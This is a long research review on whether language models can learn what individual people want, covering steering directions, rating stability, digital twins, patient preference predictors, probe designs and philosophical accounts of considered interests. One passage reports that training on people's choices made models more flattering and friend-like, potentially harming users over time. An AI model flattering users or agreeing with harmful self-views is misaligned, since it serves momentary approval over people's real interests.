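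### Your own direction or a stranger's

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with other people that the previous studies lacked. The method compares the model's activations for its first reply with those for a reply after the user gives feedback, such as "make it shorter", and averages the difference over many conversations with the same user. Adding the resulting direction while the model answers a new question should push the answer towards what that user usually asks for.

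The experiment used 40 simulated users based on LinkedIn profiles, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged which answers each user would prefer. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. With the best settings, steering with a user's own direction added 241 points on Qwen3-8B and 250 on Qwen3-32B compared with no steering.

For five of the users, Wang and colleagues also steered with other users' directions. The user's own direction did better in every setting, by 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger one. A 32-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, and a 105-point lead to about 65%. If these gaps also hold for the best settings, another user's direction would still provide roughly 170 of the 241 points on the smaller model and 145 of the 250 on the larger one.

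Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from something the users have in common, perhaps just a wish for more detailed or more practical answers. Part of the benefit is personal, but its size is very uncertain with only five target users. That part also reflects how one model plays people and another judges for them. The LinkedIn profiles listed careers and qualifications but not what kind of answers their owners like, so those preferences had to come from the simulation.

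In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) made a similar comparison with real people's choices, taken from PRISM. Diaconescu used them to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that moves the toxicity of its replies towards what people preferred. The population-wide version brought toxicity 24–31% closer to the preferred level on the hardest types of prompt. The personal version combined a small set of safety directions using weights based on each user's preferences, much as LoRe would.

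The personal version made the user's preferred reply more likely on about 60% of records, a higher rate than any other version in the thesis, but its lead was within sampling error. With 197 independent records, a rate near 60% is uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result still suggests that any benefit from personal weights on toxicity isn't large.

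### How stable are the differences?

Personal weights are useful only if the differences between people persist. If Joseph rates a reply highly on Monday and poorly on Friday, fitting his Monday ratings more closely won't help predict his Friday rating. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test whether these differences persist before modeling individual raters.

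Some people in PRISM rated replies to nearly identical prompts. Two such ratings by the same person count as conflicting if they differ by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs conflicted, but the median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their own pairs. A few raters with many pairs and fairly consistent scores presumably account for the gap. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

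These figures probably overstate how unstable people's preferences are. PRISM participants rated several replies side by side, so a friendly greeting might get 100 next to three dull ones and 50 next to three better ones, even if the rater's taste stayed the same. People also have little reason to prefer one greeting over another. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 conflicts between ratings of identical replies, and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them. In another 14, the rater seemed to be forming an opinion on the spot. One person scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

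Choices between two replies avoid the problem of a shifting scale, but they aren't very stable either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties and assume that each person has a fixed chance of choosing their usual favourite, those chances are about 85% and 71%, and even a perfect model of these people's tastes couldn't predict their individual choices more accurately than that.

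People's general descriptions of what they want seem to last longer. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written about their ideal AI two years earlier, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may readily agree with their own words, though, and nearly half edited them, mostly in small ways. The two findings are compatible if each person has lasting tastes that only loosely determine any single rating. In that case, a method that averages over many choices could recover those tastes, but one that uses only four would mostly fit noise.

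None of these studies measures how much of the disagreement between people is both stable and specific to them. To measure this, researchers would have to ask many people about the same pairs on several occasions, then compare how much each person's answers vary over time with how much people differ from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistently people answered, so we can't solve the problem of inconsistent answers by excluding certain kinds of people.

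### Style, values and interests

These methods mostly capture style. PReF's basis for its human study came from simulated users whose preferences differed on seven traits of a reply: length, formality, humour, politeness, enthusiasm, confidence and how engaging it was. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the learned functions, and its labels included "informal vs. formal". A method can't detect that one person cares about independence and another about company if the data varies only in style.

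*PerFit* gives a similar impression. Liu and colleagues looked at example paper titles from users at different distances from the common shift. The closest users liked commas and dashes, while those at a middle distance used them less and preferred phrases such as "based on". The most distant points came mainly from records with missing abstracts.

In *PRISM-X*, the trained models' advantage was no larger in conversations about values or controversial topics than in ordinary ones. PRISM has many such conversations, so it might have revealed differences in values. The strongest predictor of ratings was how specific a reply was, followed by how much it flattered or agreed with the user and how much it behaved like a friend. Longer replies also did better. Most people seem to share these preferences to some extent, and a reply can have all of these qualities whatever position it takes on abortion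 or religion.

*PEARL* (2026) checks more directly what PRISM's ratings contain. Participants had said how much they cared about eight qualities in a chatbot, including its values, creativity, factual accuracy and safety. The researchers trained a model on each person's ratings, reversed the ratings, and measured the model's prediction error. If people's statements match their behaviour, the error should be larger for those who said they cared strongly about a quality. This held for helpfulness, fluency, factual accuracy, diversity and safety, with correlations of up to 0.23, but not for values. The test used simple rules to score the replies on each quality, and such rules detect fluency much better than values, so it may have missed effects of people's values on their ratings.

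Models represent some differences in values internally. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three models statements written from 14 points of view. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, ethical positions such as utilitarianism and moral nihilism overlapped the most, sharing 17.6% of the activation's numbers. Political positions were more distinct, and between 2.1% and 5.5% of the numbers were associated with one position alone. This hints that a few shared directions might cover much ethical disagreement, while political disagreement needs more separate ones. However, a language model wrote the statements, and most people don't hold a textbook version of any of these views.

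The differences between viewpoints were large only in the last third of the layers, while *PerFit* measured its shifts halfway through a model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and methods, but a search for personal values should probably include later layers than a search for writing habits.

Weights learned from a person's choices are a less reliable guide to their interests than to their preferences. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's choices made models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and warned that both could harm users over time. If Joseph rewards a chatbot for agreeing that nobody at the care home would like him, his personal weights will give higher scores to replies that agree. Those weights would fit his choices accurately but work against his interest in having company.

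The mathematics of shared directions would work just as well for outcomes in people's lives as for chatbot replies, but the data is missing. Researchers would need many people to choose between the same options, such as a care home, a sheltered flat and a night-time carer, and a record of who chose what. Most existing datasets don't have several people judging the same pair, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to simulate them. Using a basis learned from PRISM, we might learn that Joseph likes short, friendly answers, but we would have little to go on in deciding whether he'd be happier with neighbours down the corridor.

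## Can a model predict what one person wants better than their group's average does?

A current model predicts a person's attitudes to politics, religion and family much better than their demographic group's average does when researchers give it a long interview with that person and their survey answers. It does little or no better than the average on unfamiliar questions or on choices with real money at stake.

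This limits any utility direction. If a model treats Joseph as a typical widower in his eighties, a probe on that model will score outcomes for a typical widower, however well researchers fit the probe.

### What a prediction has to beat

Suppose researchers ask 100 widowers over 80 whether they would move into a care home, and 80 say no. A model that answers "no" for every man is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about all 20 who would move. Shuffling the life stories among the men would not change its accuracy, because it uses no information about any individual.

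A prediction for one person should therefore beat the most common answer in their group, or the group's average if the answers are numbers. It also helps to know how often people repeat their own answers. Suppose that 85% of the men give the same answer two weeks later. Some studies divide a model's accuracy by this figure, which here gives 80/85, or 94%. That sounds almost perfect, but the model still knows nothing about the individual men. A more informative measure is how far the model gets from the group baseline towards the men's own consistency:

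(accuracy − group baseline) / (self-consistency − group baseline)

The model that always answers "no" scores 0 on this measure. A model with 83% accuracy scores 3/5, or 60%.

A score of 100% means the model predicts a man's answer as accurately as his own answer from two weeks earlier or later would. A model that predicted his usual answer could score above 100%, because his answers vary a little from one occasion to the next.

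### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that models can beat the group baseline. The researchers built an AI voice interviewer that talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to current social issues. The participants also took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, along with a personality test, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview.

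In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads a profile of each participant and answers as that person would. The researchers kept the question being predicted out of the profile, and they dropped 27 survey questions that resembled ones in the interview. The table gives the percentage of GSS answers that each method predicted exactly:

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
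| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3 |
| Demographics | 60.4 |
| A short self-description | 59.7 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Predicting from demographics was only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The combined profile closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic prediction's accuracy and people's consistency with their own answers. Dividing each accuracy by this self-consistency instead would give the combined profile 92% and demographics alone 76%, which would make demographics look far more useful than they are.

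Some of the improvement came from finding answers in the interview. The interview directly stated the answer to about one question in ten, and the answer could be inferred for about four in ten. For instance, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews were also longer than necessary, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of the text.

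On the personality test, the demographic predictions were off by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, no better than predicting the sample's average for everyone. The combined profile reduced the error to 0.47, closing about half the gap to the participants' own retest error of 0.30.

In the games, which included deciding how much money to share, the combined profile by contrast predicted people's choices no better than the sample's average did. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average gave an error of 0.28, demographics 0.27 and the combined profile 0.29, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. The simulated players' choices were too close to the ones that would earn them the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Three of the researchers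 have since co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, though they collected the data and ran the first analyses before that.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

A model of a particular person built from their own data is often called a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building them. 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, then answered 88 of them again. On average, their repeated answers were 81.7% consistent with their first ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins reached 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the participants' own consistency. Like the 94% in the care-home example, that ratio is flawed because it doesn't compare the predictions with the group's average.

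Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and asked their twins the same questions, using GPT-4.1. The 164 outcomes included attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers to a question track the differences between people.

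| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of the person's own answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding the person's own answers hardly changed accuracy and raised correlation only slightly. If the answers follow bell curves, the full twins would rank a random pair of people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for demographics.

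Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4. Predictions based on demographics might be 3 for both people, while the full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control.

Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help overall, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites Florès's separate analysis of the Twin-2K-500 twins, in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's answers. The sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation.

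The most likely reason Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit is the kind of question they used. The GSS asks about lasting attitudes and circumstances, which people talk about when they tell their life story. Many of the newer studies asked for reactions to things the participants had never seen. This difference could also explain why profiles helped with political attitudes on the GSS, while the twins' correlations were especially low on political questions. A stronger model can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, reached 69.0% on the GSS with the combined profiles.

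Examples of a person's past choices don't always help a language model either. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing language models 20 of a person's moral decisions barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples correctly predicted 82% of the other decisions. Part of the 82% may reflect preferences that most people share, but the language models had the same examples and made little use of them. This is a reason to fit weights to people's choices, as LoRe does, rather than just list the choices in a prompt.

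### Less varied than real people

Simulated people also vary less than real ones. The twins' answers had a smaller spread than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On the GSS, Park and colleagues found 70% of the real spread when the simulations were given demographics and 87% when they were given the combined profile. The simulated people's political attitudes also matched their ideology too closely. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 for real participants, 0.57 for simulations given demographics and 0.38 for those given the combined profile.

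Low variation is a fault in a simulated population, but not necessarily in a set of individual predictions. If a model has only weak evidence about how much each widower wants company, its best guess for each man is close to the average. If its guesses have a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, the squared error is smallest when the guesses have a fifth of the spread of those answers. Adding random variety would make the simulated widowers look more realistic but make the prediction for Joseph worse. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that matching the distribution of answers better can reduce accuracy on single responses.

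More importantly, the twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by 0.175 from the same model's answers without personal information and by 0.252 from the people's own answers. Part of the second difference comes from randomness in human answers, which no twin can match. The twins' answers were also not just cautious guesses about a typical American, since their average on a typical question was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. A model with little information about Joseph may therefore attribute its own default view to him, rather than his view or his group's.

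With a richer profile, a model's predictions can match the person's answers more often than they match its own uninformed predictions. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only demographics, its predictions matched its uninformed ones on 75% of GSS questions and the person's real answers on 61%. With the interview and survey answers, they matched its uninformed predictions on 64% and the person's answers on 73%.

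### When a patient can't answer

Doctors and families have to predict what a patient would want when the patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. Most American states ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, mostly relatives, answered hypothetical questions separately. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that accuracy was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% for those involving dementia.

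Surrogates were no more accurate overall when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates who had heard the patient's views were more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that ignores who the patient is. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. On average, surrogates who knew the patient personally did no better than a rule based on what most Americans want.

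Raw agreement can hide this completely. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 emergency-department patients and the people accompanying them about four decisions after an imagined stroke. From the published counts, we can work out how well a rule would do if it gave every patient the most common answer:

| Choice | Companion agreed with patient | Most common answer for everyone |
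|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a clot-removal procedure | 87.0% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard trial | 74.0% | 78.5% |
| The drug or a trial with changing odds of each treatment | 49.0% | 58.0% |

The rule is more accurate than the companions in every comparison. On the first decision, only five patients refused the drug, and only one of their companions predicted the refusal. Bryant and colleagues conclude that surrogates predict choices about standard treatment accurately, but the 96% mainly reflects how many people want the drug. The comparison is slightly unfair to the companions, because the rule takes the most common answer from the same patients it predicts. Companions also answered the same question for themselves before rating how sure they were that the patient had agreed, so some may have given their own preference.

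### Predicting from the group or from the person

Such results prompted proposals for a patient preference predictor, which Rid and Wendler set out formally in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, then predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that even an accurate predictor would fail to respect patients, because it relies on what similar people want rather than on the patient's own values.

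Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). The P4 would be a language model trained further on material from or about the patient, such as emails, health records, social media posts and questionnaire answers. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they reply to their critics.

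Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, warned that the P4 might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that further training could solve. The digital twins show that this happens, and the newest interview-based simulations show that a good profile can reduce it, at least on survey questions. To argue that the P4 is feasible, Earp and colleagues cite an interview study with "about 85%" accuracy. That study is an earlier version of the one by Park and colleagues, and its 85% is accuracy divided by self-consistency. Predictions from demographics alone now score 76% on that measure.

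Other critics doubt that social media posts are good data, since people often present an edited version of themselves there. Earp and colleagues answer that interviews and questionnaires could replace posts, and that conversations about future care can also push people towards respectable answers. Some critics also want the P4 to be much more accurate than relatives before anyone pays for it. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 only as accurate as relatives would still help patients who have none, and would ease the burden on other patients' families.

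*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if the patient left relevant evidence, the family could use it directly, and if not, the P4 has no personal information to base a prediction on. The interview study suggests that a P4 could still help when the evidence is indirect, because answers that a model could infer were about four times as common as answers the person had stated. However, a relative might draw many of the same inferences, and nobody compared relatives' inferences with a model's.

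Tests of medical predictors are still at an early stage. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and others, describes one of the first predictors, built with conventional machine learning and data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model was trained on demographics, one on the kind of data found in health records and one on richer personal information. All three predicted people's resuscitation preferences more accurately than their partners did, with a best accuracy of 70.6%. Because this includes the demographic model, a model can outperform partners without knowing anything about a person beyond their demographics.

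*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tests whether GPT-4 can predict a patient's choices between cancer treatments from their earlier choices. GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time for 50 synthetic patients based on real data. The paper compares this with 50% for caregivers, well below the 68% in the review, but doesn't report how accurate it would be to predict that each patient chooses what most patients chose. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. It gives neither the number of participants nor a group baseline, so the figure is hard to interpret.

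Even a perfect record of what a patient once said could mislead. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A predictor trained on Ruth's answers at 75 might no longer be right about her at 85.

### Which of Joseph's wishes a model could predict

After a long interview, a current model could probably infer that Joseph misses company and whether he distrusts institutions. On lasting attitudes like these, the model's accuracy is about two-thirds of the way from that of guessing the group's answer to the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Predicting whether he would accept a place in a particular home at a particular price is more like predicting responses to the unfamiliar questions and the money games, where personal profiles added little or nothing. If the model is told only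 that he is an elderly widower, it will do hardly better on any of these questions than guessing the most common answer.

A probe might recover a little more about what a person wants than the model's answers show. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the same questions, which raised its accuracy with the combined profiles from 69.0% to 75.2%. With demographics alone, the trained model reached 62.2%, so the training mostly helped it use the information it was given about each person. Fitting a probe to many people's real choices about care could have a similar effect, but these experiments tested models' answers and did not test linear readouts of their activations.

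## How could a probe recover what a particular person would want on reflection?

No published work seems to have fitted a probe or a personal score to people's considered interests, though researchers have fitted probes to models' choices and personal scores to people's choices. A probe for considered interests would need a formula whose output depends on the person. The harder requirement is training labels that record what people want once they are informed and have had time to think.

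### Three ways to put the person into the score

The simplest design keeps one direction for everyone and adds a description of the person to the text that the model reads:

score = w · x(o, p)

Here x(o, p) is the activation for outcome o and person p. The persona experiments used this kind of score with a constant added. Researchers would need descriptions of many people and a record of what each chose. A newcomer would only have to supply a description. The ranking can change with the description, but it will be wrong wherever the model portrays Joseph incorrectly.

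Even when a linear probe doesn't have to account for individual differences, it may predict human choices only weakly. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that a probe on a small model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, picked the chatbot reply that people preferred in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Alternatively, each person could have a separate direction:

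score = w_p · x(o)

This requires many choices from every person. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers and Joseph compares 30 pairs of options. The fit uses only the 30 differences between paired activations, which span at most 30 of the 4,096 dimensions. If a new option differs from the old ones mainly in other dimensions, Joseph's choices carry almost no information about it. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that adapting a model's parameters to one user's limited feedback increases the risk of overfitting. The problem would be worse for considered judgments, which take much longer to collect than quick choices. The design also can't score anything for a person who hasn't answered yet.

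A bilinear probe computes each person's direction from facts about them:

score = x(o)ᵀ M z(p)

The activation x(o) now represents only the outcome, and z(p) is a short list of numbers about the person, such as survey answers. M is a table of weights with a row for each number in the activation and a column for each number in z(p). Multiplying M by z(p) gives that person's direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation.

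Suppose the activation has just two numbers, for independence and company. Staying at home is (3, 1) and moving into care is (1, 3). The facts about each person are attachment to their house and loneliness, which are (0.9, 0.2) for Ruth and (0.3, 0.8) for Joseph. Let M add each person's attachment to their weight on independence, subtract half their loneliness from it, and use their loneliness as the weight on company:

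| | Direction M z(p) | Staying at home | Moving into care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (0.8, 0.2) | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Joseph | (−0.1, 0.8) | 0.5 | 2.3 |

If Amina, the newcomer, has 0.4 for both facts, her direction is (0.2, 0.4). Care then scores 1.4 for her and home scores 1.0, before she has made any choices. LoRe, by contrast, has to estimate a newcomer's weights from their choices.

The bilinear design needs choices from many varied people and the same kinds of facts about each of them. With 4,096 numbers in the activation and 32 about the person, M has 131,072 weights. Researchers could reduce this to 16,512 by making each personal direction a mixture of four shared ones.

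The main weakness is that people with the same z(p) get the same direction. If z(p) records only age, sex and widowhood, Joseph gets the same direction as every other widower his age. *Using Context Is Not Enough* raises a similar concern about compressing a user's preferences into one list of numbers. The design also adds up the effects of separate facts, so if loneliness matters only to people who can still hear a conversation, it will miss this unless z(p) includes the combination of loneliness and hearing.

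The probe can also fail to distinguish between people. If the first number in z(p) is always 1, the first column of M is a direction that everyone shares, and the other columns adjust it for each person. When there is too little data to estimate the adjustments, a regularized fit shrinks them towards zero, leaving roughly the same direction for everyone.

### The closest existing systems

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) built something close to the bilinear design, although it steers a model instead of scoring outcomes. One network compresses a person's survey answers into 32 numbers. Another turns those numbers into a direction, which the researchers add to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct while it answers other questions. They trained the system on 3,956 people from the World Values Survey's American and British samples and tested it on 848 others.

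Without steering, the model put everyone in the same place. With steering, its answers gave new people positions that had a 0.73 correlation with their real ones on the main axis, which runs roughly from religious traditionalism to its opposite. Xu and colleagues also swapped people's 32 numbers and found that the part of the system that predicts answers directly was 8.7 percentage points more accurate with the right person's numbers than with a stranger's.

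VISTA compares less favourably with plain text. With the same survey answers in the prompt, the model did 2.6 points worse than VISTA overall but matched it on the questions that divided people most, which are the ones where we would want a personal direction. The survey also recorded people's first answers, with no chance to reconsider them.

Joseph's direction might need to change with the question, since his wish for company matters more to where he lives than to which painkiller he takes. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet Pilot*, describe FleetPilot, a system whose directions depend on both the user and the query. It works as follows:

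1. For each of a user's past requests, the model reads the request and the recorded response twice, once alongside related items from that user's history and once alongside items from other people's.
2. The system averages the activations over the words of the response and subtracts the second average from the first. The response is identical both times, so the difference must come from the history.
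3. When a new query arrives, the system finds the past requests most similar to it, averages their directions and adds the result to the model's activations.

On a headline-writing task with 200 users, FleetPilot's word overlap with the users' real headlines was 0.182, compared with 0.167 for the best version that only put examples in the prompt. On writing abstracts, FleetPilot scored 0.392 with about six past records per user and 0.397 with about 59. Du and colleagues acknowledge that differences in topic or length between the two histories could also affect a direction. The task rewards imitating what someone wrote, so it provides no evidence about their interests. A bilinear probe could still borrow the idea by letting z(p) depend on the question.

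Some evidence also suggests that computing a person's parameters from their past writing works better than fitting them separately for each person. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares small personal adjustments to a 1-billion-parameter model on a writing task. At the smaller of two adjustment sizes, adjustments fitted separately to each user beat a shared adjustment for 60% of users. Adjustments that a network generated from the user's past writing beat it for 77%, but for only 26% when the network received a different user's writing.

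### What a person would want if informed

Building a probe for considered interests requires defining them. On full-information accounts, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew enough about their options. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) lists many philosophers who have developed or endorsed such accounts, including Harsanyi, whose theorem supports a single social utility function. Richard Brandt's version relies on the desires that would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly confronted the relevant facts.

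Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie, "Lonnie-Plus", would know that Lonnie needs clear fluids and how unpleasant he would find them.

On Railton's account, we should ask what Lonnie-Plus, Lonnie's fully informed self, would want Lonnie to want given Lonnie's actual situation, not what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus has no use for a guidebook because he already has all the information there is, but Lonnie might need one badly. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows why this matters with the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a hard problem has little bearing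 on what would be good for the labourer.

This makes the target specific to the person. Lonnie-Plus's advice depends on Lonnie's body, his tastes, the tastes he could acquire and the drinks available to him. Ruth's informed self would have to consider her fifty years in the house, and Joseph's his loneliness. Their advice could differ even if both knew the same facts about care homes.

Connie Rosati argues that full-information accounts can lose their connection with what the person cares about. Norlin's (1995) review of her paper gives the example of a blunt person who hurts her friends. An adviser needs empathy to understand how she hurts them, but the blunt person may lack empathy and be unmoved by the advice. Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser could exist, because fully appreciating a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" requires different personalities,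 and someone who could adopt both might have no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

David Velleman objects in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988) that the same information may produce different desires depending on whether it is presented vividly as a picture, a story or a set of figures. Ruth might react differently to a statistic about hip fractures than to a film of someone lying on a kitchen floor. If no presentation is the correct one, "what Ruth would want if informed" may have several answers.

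Shemmer adds that the adviser needs some standard for turning its own desires into advice. We can't require the adviser to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting the person's wellbeing, which is what the account is supposed to define.

Norlin suggests avoiding Rosati's objections by counting only the information that a person is capable of having. This seems right for a probe, because nobody can collect labels from an all-knowing Ruth, but researchers could ask the real Ruth again after she has visited two homes, learned her risk of falling and tried a night-time carer. That wouldn't answer Velleman's objection, but researchers could also present the facts in several forms and keep only the judgments that stay the same.

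If a person's desires are what make things good for them, why should information matter? David Enoch compares idealising desires to putting new batteries in a watch, which makes sense only because there is a correct time independent of the watch. Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream has them cleanse their palate between flavours, but it doesn't assume that one flavour is best regardless of taste. Sobel's reply supports collecting labels after a trial stay in a care home, since a fortnight there is the closest someone can get to sampling life in the home.

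### If some goods are the same for everyone

Many philosophers reject the idea that a person's good depends on their desires. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) describes objective list theories, on which certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them. If friendship is on the list, it is good for Joseph even if he has persuaded himself that he prefers to be alone.

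A shared direction would then be partly right, because the goods would be the same for Ruth and Joseph. But an option can provide different amounts of those goods to different people. A care home might give Joseph his only regular company while taking Ruth away from neighbours she sees every day. One direction could be right for both only if the activations encode each person's circumstances. The same is true if only happiness matters, as hedonism holds, because different things make different people happy.

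Objective list theories favour using one direction for everyone, with a detailed description of each life. Full-information accounts make it more likely that the weights have to vary between people. A bilinear probe with a shared column allows both common weights and personal adjustments, and the size of the adjustments would indicate how much people's considered judgments differ. Their size wouldn't show which theory is correct, because people could disagree even after reflection and some could be mistaken.

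### What could serve as a label

The most practical label is the choice a person makes after receiving information and discussing it, recorded with their earlier choice to show whether they changed their mind. Railton warns that informing someone may disturb the psychology we want to measure. If a film about falls frightens Ruth, her answer that afternoon may reflect her fear more than the information, so researchers should ask her again some weeks later.

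People can also report whether they regret or endorse a decision after living with it. These reports draw on experience that no briefing can supply, but they cover only the option the person took. If Joseph moves into care and is glad he did, we still don't know how he would have felt at home with a night-time carer. Comparing people who move with people who stay won't fully answer this, because the two groups differ in other ways. Joseph may also be glad partly because he has lowered his expectations.

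Advice from a later self comes closest to Railton's definition. Researchers could ask Joseph, two years after he moves, what he would tell his earlier self who was still deciding. To answer, he would have to consider his earlier situation, which he wouldn't have to do if they asked how satisfied he is now. But he may remember that situation badly, and the move may have changed what he values, which is a milder form of Rosati's difficulty. His advice might also come too late to help him, though it could still be used to train a probe for other people.

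A quicker option is to show people what a fitted model has inferred about them. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a model of a participant's preferences produces statements in ordinary language, and the participant affirms or removes each one. Joseph might remove "prefers to be alone" even though it fits his choices. That would be evidence that he doesn't endorse those choices, although people may also reject accurate but unflattering statements.

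If a choice made after a trial stay matches advice given two years later, that would be good evidence of a considered interest. These labels will sometimes conflict, and researchers should then leave the case out of training or mark it as uncertain, since averaging the two would create a judgment that Joseph never made.

### How far people move when they deliberate

A single direction fitted to considered judgments would be enough if reflection brought everyone to the same view. The best evidence against such convergence comes from *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), which analysed two large online events about virtual worlds and generative AI. Participants rated policies from 0 to 10 before and after reading balanced briefings, talking in small groups and questioning experts. Control groups answered the same questions twice without taking part.

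The researchers measured how much people changed places relative to one another. Take two participants at random and note which of them supports a policy more. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, so (1 + τ)/2 is the share that keep it. The first row of the table converts the median τ for each group in this way:

| | 2022: took part | 2022: control | 2023: took part | 2023: control |
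|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people who kept their order | 62% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Questions on which disagreement grew | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Individuals' answers changed a lot, but most of that change also appeared in the control groups. Deliberation reversed only about two or three more pairs in every hundred than the control groups did. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a considered change, and any study that collects labels this way needs a control group.

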